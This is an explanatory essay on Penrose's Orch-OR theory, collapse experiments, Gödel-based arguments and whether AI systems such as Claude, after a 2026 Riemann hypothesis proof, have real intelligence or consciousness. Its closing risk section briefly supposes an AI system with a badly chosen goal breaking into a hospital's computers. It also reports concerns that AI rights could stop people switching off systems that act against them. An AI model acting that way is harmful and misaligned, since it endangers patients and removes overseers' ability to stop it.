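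Since 2014 they have also considered collapses after only 10⁻⁷ seconds. The superposition would then need to survive for far less time, but it would have to include about 10¹⁵ tubulins, 50,000 times as many.

Penrose's use of Orch-OR depends on four claims: that quantum effects occur in microtubules, that these effects influence consciousness, that gravity causes collapse, and that collapse is not computable. Evidence for one doesn't establish the next. For example, microtubules could have quantum effects that play no part in consciousness, and gravity could cause collapses that a computer can simulate.

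### Keeping a superposition intact

An object in a superposition stops showing quantum behaviour when its surroundings start to carry information about where it is. This process, called decoherence, can be extremely fast. If a speck of dust in water were in a superposition of two places a centimetre apart, the first water molecule to hit it would destroy the superposition for all practical purposes.

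Tegmark, who later debated Penrose at HowTheLightGetsIn, calculated how long superpositions could last in the brain. He first considered a neuron that is both firing and not firing, with about a million sodium ions both inside and outside the cell. Collisions with other ions or with water would destroy this superposition in about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. For microtubules, he considered an electrical disturbance that moves along the tube and is in two places at once. He found that a single nearby ion would destroy this superposition in about 10⁻¹³ seconds. It would have to last about 250 billion times longer to collapse at 25 milliseconds.

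In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?* (2002), Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński replied that Tegmark had tested a different theory. They agreed that neurons were unlikely to be in a superposition of firing and not firing, but Orch-OR doesn't need them to be. For microtubules, Tegmark had assumed that the two superposed positions were at least 24 nanometres apart, while Orch-OR separates atomic nuclei by about their own width, millions of times less. The three researchers changed this distance, treated tubulin as an electric dipole instead of a net charge, and accounted for the surrounding fluid, which weakens electric forces. These changes raised their estimate of how long the superposition would last to between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ seconds.

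That is still at least 250 times too short. To make up the difference, Hagan and colleagues hypothesized that a gel of the protein actin surrounds bundles of microtubules inside neurons and shields them from disturbances, which would extend the time to between 10⁻² and 10⁻¹ seconds. Their calculation also uses the dipole of a single tubulin, whereas Orch-OR needs billions of tubulins in one joint superposition, which would normally decohere much faster. In 2004, *Quantum Models of Mind* recalculated the time as about 10⁻⁹ seconds using electric charges and 10⁻¹⁶ seconds using dipoles.

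Hagan and colleagues rightly pointed out that Tegmark's formula implies superpositions disappear faster as the brain gets colder, the opposite of what experimenters find. But their own corrected formula has the same defect. None of these numbers is a reliable measurement of what happens in a living cell, but nobody has shown that the conditions Orch-OR needs exist there.

### Light from tubulin

There is better evidence that microtubules have quantum effects of some kind. Tubulin contains tryptophan, an amino acid that absorbs ultraviolet light and re-emits some of it. In *Ultraviolet Superradiance from Mega-Networks of Tryptophan in Biological Architectures*, Babcock, Montes-Cabrera and colleagues (2024) measured the proportion of absorbed photons that were re-emitted. It was 12.4% for tryptophan alone in solution, 10.6% for tryptophan in separate tubulin units, and 17.6% for tryptophan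 in assembled microtubules.

They attribute the increase to superradiance, in which many molecules share an excitation and emit light together, faster than any of them would alone. They didn't measure how quickly the light fades, which would be necessary to confirm this. They used tubulin from pig brains in a laboratory solution. Their predictions of much stronger effects in bundles of microtubules, like those in nerve fibres, come from simulations.

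Other experimenters tracked energy moving between tryptophans in microtubules. According to *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning*, it travelled 6.6 nanometres on average, and the anaesthetics etomidate and isoflurane reduced this to 5.6 and 5.8 nanometres respectively. Orch-OR's supporters had predicted that anaesthetics would interfere with such effects. But even without the drugs, the energy travelled less than the length of one tubulin unit, and Orch-OR requires a superposition that extends across thousands of neurons.

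In both experiments, ultraviolet light briefly excited electrons. Neither group put atomic nuclei into a superposition of two places, the kind that matters for gravitational collapse. In October 2026, *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* was still arguing for a direct measurement of quantum coherence in microtubules.

### Rats under anaesthetic

If anaesthetics work by disturbing microtubules, they might be less effective after a drug that stabilises microtubules. Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*. They repeatedly gave eight male rats the anaesthetic isoflurane and timed how long each took to lose the reflex to turn over when placed on its back. After an injection of epothilone B, a cancer drug that binds to microtubules, the rats took an average of 69 seconds longer (p = 0.0016).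 Seven of the eight took longer, and the people timing them didn't know when the rats had received the drug.

The main weakness is that every rat had its drug-free sessions first, so tolerance to isoflurane could have caused some of the delay. Khan and colleagues estimated that tolerance could account for up to 40 seconds, although they found no statistically significant tolerance over the relevant interval. When they left out eight outlying measurements, the 95% confidence interval for the delay was 12.8 to 43.0 seconds, so a 40-second effect from tolerance could explain almost all of the delay. In four other rats that never received the drug, the time also rose by an average of 69 seconds over about ten weeks of sessions.

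A later study in mice, which used other drugs that act on microtubules, gives the result some support. Michael Wiest, who led the rat study, wrote in *Conscious active inference II* that the mouse results "dramatically confirmed" that such drugs interact with isoflurane. Ma and Wang describe the mouse results as a broad replication, but call for larger, preregistered studies by independent laboratories.

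Even a large and reliable effect would not show whether anything quantum was involved. Microtubules carry materials around neurons, and an anaesthetic that disrupted this transport could weaken the signals between neurons by ordinary chemical means. Khan and colleagues accept that their result may be consistent with such explanations. They consider the experiment a stricter test of Orch-OR, which specifically predicts that microtubules matter. However, they measured behaviour, not a quantum state.

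### The search under Gran Sasso

A direct test of objective reduction would put something fairly heavy into a superposition and time its collapse. In 2003 Penrose and three other physicists proposed using a tiny mirror of about 10⁻¹² kilograms, whose superposition should collapse within 2 to 13 milliseconds by his formula. Nobody has yet isolated such a mirror well enough.

Donadi and colleagues looked for a side effect of collapse instead. If collapses happen at random, they give particles small kicks, which make charged particles emit radiation. The amount of radiation depends on R₀, the length over which the mass of each nucleus is spread out. Halving R₀ makes the radiation eight times as strong. On Penrose's account, R₀ is the size of the nucleus's wave function, which is about 0.05 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres in a cold germanium crystal.

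The team ran a germanium detector for about 62 days in a laboratory beneath Gran Sasso, a mountain in Italy, where the rock blocks nearly all cosmic rays. They counted 576 events in the energy range they studied and expected 506 from known background sources. By their formula, Penrose's value of R₀ would have added about 140,000 events. They concluded that R₀ must be at least 0.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about eleven times Penrose's value, and that this ruled out his proposal in its present form.

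However, the predicted kicks come from an equation by the Hungarian physicist Lajos Diósi, who had independently reached a similar formula for τ. Diósi worked out how a collapse would unfold over time, which Penrose never did. The experiment ruled out Diósi's equation combined with Penrose's value of R₀. Three of the original team, including Diósi, now emphasise this distinction. Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026) write in *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?* that Penrose's formula for the lifetime of a superposition "was not tested at all", since by itself it predicts no radiation.

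According to McQueen, Penrose avoids predicting the radiation by proposing that collapse is instantaneous and acts backwards in time. Once it has happened, the particle has been in roughly one place all along, so nothing kicked it. Penrose hasn't given this idea an exact mathematical form, so experimenters can't yet work out what else it predicts. McQueen still considers it reasonable for him to wait for better concepts, because the existing precise models have serious problems of their own.

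The limits on Diósi's version have become stricter. Curceanu and colleagues report that data from XENONnT, a liquid-xenon dark-matter detector, have raised the minimum R₀ to 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, more than eight times the Gran Sasso figure. A larger R₀ also slows collapse, which is a problem for anyone who wants to base Orch-OR on Diósi's equation. Using the Gran Sasso limit, some of the same physicists calculated that a collapse after 25 milliseconds would involve 4 × 10¹⁷ neurons, about four million times the number in a human brain.

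### A law that nobody has written down

Penrose's formula gives the average time before a collapse, but it doesn't determine which alternative survives. Anything non-computable would have to come in at that selection, so the mirror experiment could confirm the formula without showing that collapse involves anything non-computable.

In standard quantum mechanics, the result of a collapse is random. A computer can simulate this by calculating the probability of each result and using a random number generator to choose one. The simulation wouldn't reproduce each collapse in a particular brain, but it would behave in ways that the brain could have behaved, and with the right frequencies. In 1956 Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro proved that fair coin tosses don't let a Turing machine compute any function that it couldn't compute without them. Diósi's equation describes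 random collapses of this kind, so even if it were correct and gravity caused collapse, a computer could still simulate the statistics.

Penrose therefore needs results that are neither random nor computable. Such results are logically possible. In *Shadows of the Mind*, he describes a toy universe whose next state depends on whether a certain set of tiles can cover an infinite plane without gaps. No program can answer that question for every set of tiles, so no computer can fully simulate this universe, even though it follows an exact law. But nobody, including Penrose, has written down such a law for collapse.

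Experimenters couldn't find a non-computable process just by recording results, because for any finite list of results there is a program that prints that list. Physicists would need a well-tested theory of collapse, and then a proof that its equations are not computable. They would also have to explain why the results of collapse help people recognise mathematical truths, since a process can be non-computable and still be useless for proving Goodstein's theorem. Penrose's main reason for thinking that collapse is non-computable is still his argument from Gödel's theorem.

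### Could someone build a conscious device?

Penrose's view does not restrict consciousness to living things. Towards the end of *Shadows of the Mind*, he allows that people might one day build a device with real intelligence, as long as it used the physical process that produces awareness in brains and was not controlled by computation alone. Such a device would not be a computer in Turing's sense.

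Today's quantum computers don't qualify, because they can't compute anything that a Turing machine couldn't. A simulation of the right device wouldn't qualify either, because simulating an orchestrated collapse on a chip doesn't produce one. If collapse is non-computable, the simulation also couldn't reproduce everything the device could do. If collapse is random, the simulation could behave just as the device might, and a supporter of Orch-OR could still deny that it was conscious. But Penrose could no longer use collapse to explain how people understand things that no computer could work out.

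## Does it follow that AI has no real intelligence?

Even if the brain does something non-computable, Penrose needs another step to conclude that machines aren't really intelligent. He gave it in Geneva on 15 May 2018, at a summit run by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. The source is a rough transcript from live captions, ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit Opening Keynote* (2018). Asked what is right and wrong with the term "artificial intelligence", Penrose replied that it is a misnomer to call a device intelligent when it understands nothing, and repeated his view that understanding requires awareness. Since he thinks computers have no awareness, he concludes that they aren't really intelligent in the normal sense of the word. He said that "artificial cleverness would be okay", and suggested the abbreviation "AC".

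He returned to the phrase in This Is World's *Gödel's theorem debunks the most important AI myth* (2025), a half-hour video interview. According to a machine-made summary on TubeGraph, he compared AI to mathematics students who cleverly repeat what they have learned without understanding it. A teacher can usually catch such a student by setting an unfamiliar problem, but it is less clear whether Penrose thinks a similar test would catch a computer.

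### A definition or a prediction?

Penrose could mean that "real intelligence" is ability plus awareness. In that case a computer could prove every theorem mathematicians have ever proved and still not be intelligent, because no performance would count as evidence of awareness. The claim that AI has no real intelligence might then be true, but we could learn nothing from it about what computers can do.

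Penrose went further in his 2012 University of Oxford interview, rejecting the idea that consciousness is an epiphenomenon, a by-product of brain activity that changes nothing. He thinks it affects behaviour and evolved because it gave animals a strong advantage. He also said that no computation, however complicated, could do the things consciousness is used for. If so, computers must fail at some tasks that people can do.

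Penrose needs this bolder claim because he uses natural selection to argue against an unknown algorithm in our heads, and natural selection acts only on behavior. If a computer without awareness could behave in all the same ways, an algorithm would have served our ancestors just as well, and this argument would fail.

Penrose told the ITU audience roughly where he expects AI's limit to be. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, controls a pianist's fingers or a tennis player's muscles without conscious thought, and he thinks AI may well match it. He compared the cerebrum, by contrast, to a programmer. A learner driver, for example, consciously works out what to do, and the cerebellum later takes over the routine. On this view, finding a new proof is work for the cerebrum, so computers should struggle with it.

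### The chess position

In 2017 Penrose publicised a chess position that looks hopeless for White but that White can draw. White has only a king and four pawns, while Black has a king, a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns. The two sides' pawns are locked together, and Black's king, queen and rooks are stuck behind them unless White moves a pawn. Black's bishops are free, but all three can only move on dark squares. White's pawns are all on light squares, so the bishops can't capture them. If White keeps the king on light squares as well, Black can never attack it, and the game is a draw.

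Chess players see this quickly. Chess programs traditionally search through possible moves and score the resulting positions, largely by counting pieces, and by that count Black is far ahead. A player can claim a draw once each side has made 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, but a program would have to search all 100 of those moves to find the draw. In 2021 Stockfish, one of the strongest programs, still rated White as losing badly.

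This is a weakness in how programmers built these programs, and they could fix it. A short routine could list every square that each Black piece could ever reach while White's pawns stay put, then check whether White's king has somewhere safe to go. Chess also has a finite number of positions, so an algorithm could in principle work out the right result for all of them, which means no chess position can show that people do something non-computable.

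Penrose accepts that programmers can make such repairs. He told the ITU audience about a chess position he had made up in which Fritz, a grandmaster-strength program, made a stupid mistake and lost. Once you see what Fritz was missing, he said, you can add it to the program so that it won't make that mistake again. In his view, the person supplies the understanding and the program only gets a translation of it.

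### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics is a harder test. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which equals the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … when s is greater than 1 and can be extended to complex numbers. The function equals zero at the negative even numbers, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of ½. The hypothesis implies that the number of primes up to x stays within roughly √x times the logarithm of x of a standard estimate.

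The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its mathematical library, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day. They had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independently written checkers had accepted it. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Michael Rubinstein (2026) reported that his own check found the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

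The Riemann hypothesis is also the kind of statement that Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem is about. In 2002 Jeffrey Lagarias showed that it is true exactly if every whole number n satisfies

σ(n) ≤ Hₙ + e^(Hₙ) ln(Hₙ)

where σ(n) is the sum of the numbers that divide n, and Hₙ is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. For 12, the left side is 28 and the right side is about 28.3. Imagine a program that tests 1, 2, 3 and so on, and halts if it finds a number that breaks the rule. The Riemann hypothesis amounts to the claim that this program never halts.

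A single theorem can't settle what algorithms in general can prove, so the proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't refute Penrose's logical argument, just as Goodstein's theorem couldn't establish it. Lean's axioms were enough to prove the hypothesis, so a program that listed every possible Lean proof in order of length would eventually have found one without any insight, but the search would have taken unimaginably long. The proof does count against the more practical belief that finding deep mathematics in a reasonable time takes an insight computers can't have. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to remember the proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans in arguably their hardest mental endeavour.

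### Whose understanding was it?

Penrose's remarks about Fritz suggest a reply. At the ITU summit, someone in the audience asked how machine learning could get from spotting patterns to reasoning. Penrose answered that machine learning won't understand anything, but that people can keep putting their own understanding into it, one step at a time. He said this eight years before the Riemann proof, but by the same reasoning, the understanding behind the proof would be that of Alpöge and the mathematicians whose writing Claude was trained on.

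This has some merit. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports Alpöge's account of the discovery. He says he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The discovery was joint work, so it can't show what Claude would have found alone.

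Claude had much less help with Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Anthropic, a team of Claude agents wrote a complete Lean proof of it in eleven days in August 2026. People sometimes commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. But Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s, so this tested Claude's ability to carry out a known kind of proof in full detail much more than its ability to make discoveries.

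A smaller result from the same month fits Penrose's reply less well. Anthropic had asked Claude to try the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it produced a new result about the zeta function, and Alpöge and a colleague then studied its work to understand it. Claude had built on earlier mathematicians' ideas, as mathematicians do, but here people were learning from the program's output.

Anyone who gives this reply also concedes a lot. If people can put their understanding into a program that then uses it to find new theorems, at least that much of what understanding does is computable. Penrose can still say that no program will ever contain all of it, but his only argument for that relies on Gödel's theorem, and it fails if people can't know that their own reasoning is sound.

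In a different reply published by the IAI, *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that people should be able to share a proof, grasp it and gain insight from it. The Riemann proof does not yet meet that standard. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts its length at 60,000 pages and calls it basically incomprehensible. Rubinstein has been writing a guide for human readers with the help of AI models. By 22 November it was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove.

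Penrose could use this argument. He said in 2012 that a computer can check a proof without having any idea what it is doing, and he could say the same about finding one. But this would help him only if "real intelligence" is a matter of definition. If Claude helped to settle the Riemann hypothesis without understanding anything, understanding is less necessary for mathematical discovery than he supposed.

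People can read and follow some of AI's results. The Jacobian conjecture said that a function built from polynomials has an inverse of the same kind if its Jacobian determinant (a measure of how it stretches volumes) is the same non-zero number everywhere. In July 2026 Alpöge posted a counterexample that a language model had found. It is a function in three dimensions whose determinant is always −2, but it has no inverse because it sends several different points to the same place. As Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* explains, the counterexample fits in a single social media post, and mathematicians could easily check it.

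### Doubting machine consciousness without Gödel

None of these results shows that Claude is conscious. Many people who doubt that it is have no interest in Gödel's theorem. The neuroscientists Anil Seth and Giulio Tononi and the philosopher Ned Block think silicon-based AI is unlikely ever to be conscious, however intelligent it becomes. Their article, *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be* (Seth, Block and Tononi, 2026), appeared in *Nature* in October 2026. *Unconscious by default?* (Fleming, 2026) lists their grounds: intelligence and consciousness are different things, there are good objections to the idea that the right computation is enough for consciousness, and several theories tie consciousness to what a system is made of.

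Tononi's theory, for example, ties consciousness to how the physical parts of a system affect one another. Under this theory, a conventional computer could simulate a brain perfectly and still not be conscious. Seth thinks the brain's biology matters, because living things constantly work to keep themselves alive. The New World quotes him as saying that with brains it is "hard and perhaps impossible to separate what they do from what they ...".

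They share Penrose's conclusion about consciousness but reject his claim that intelligence requires it. Their position is much easier to reconcile with the events of 2026 because it allows for an unconscious machine that proves the Riemann hypothesis.

Seth and colleagues also face a problem that Penrose avoids by saying that consciousness affects behaviour. Fleming, who studies consciousness, points out that they define intelligence as performing functions of any kind. Anything an AI system can do then counts as evidence of intelligence and never of consciousness, so they rule out AI consciousness by argument before anyone runs an experiment. In people, researchers have made progress by comparing conscious and unconscious processing, and have linked consciousness to functions such as monitoring one's own thoughts. Fleming thinks experiments should determine whether those functions need biology.

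Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, takes the opposite view. In a 2025 interview he said that AI systems are already conscious. He asked listeners to imagine replacing one of their neurons with a tiny device that behaves exactly as the neuron did. They would presumably still be conscious, and he saw no reason why replacing the rest one by one should change that.

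Penrose would object that if the device is a computer, it can't behave exactly like the neuron, because the neuron uses non-computable physics. Tononi can accept that the behaviour would be the same but deny that consciousness has to follow. Even if Hinton's argument works, it shows only that some artificial system could be conscious. Claude and its competitors are not neuron-by-neuron copies of a brain, so Hinton needs a further reason to think that they are conscious now.

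*AI and Consciousness* cites a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers in which 25% expected conscious AI within ten years and 70% expected it by 2100.

### What this means for risk

Penrose's worries about AI mostly concern consciousness. According to TubeGraph's summary of the 2025 interview, he said the greatest risk is people believing that machines are conscious, and that it would be worse if they really were. He had given part of the reason at the ITU summit, where he said you would have to ask a conscious computer whether it minded being turned off. Seth raises a similar concern in Noema's *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, warning that if we give AI systems rights, we may be unable to turn them off even when they act against our interests.

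The ITU audience also asked Penrose about Stephen Hawking's fear that AI could threaten human existence. He replied that it would become a worry if people built devices that went beyond computers and used the physics he associates with consciousness. He thought this was far in the future. He said of today's computers that "you can kick them, throw them in the bin", because they don't feel a thing.

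That is a good reason not to worry about hurting a computer, but it doesn't show that computers are safe. A chess program will trap your queen without being aware that it is playing chess. It only needs a way to predict what its moves will lead to and a rule for choosing between them. A more general system could use the same abilities to break into a hospital's computers, either because someone told it to or because its designers gave it a badly chosen goal. The harm it could do depends on how well it plans and what it has access to, so "artificial cleverness" would be enough to make it dangerous.

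The Riemann proof makes it hard to rely on unaware machines failing at anything that takes deep thought. If they were bound to fail, they would be poor at planning and research, and Penrose's view would be more reassuring. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, asks whether the proof is an early warning of dangerously advanced AI, and that question doesn't depend on whether Claude is conscious.
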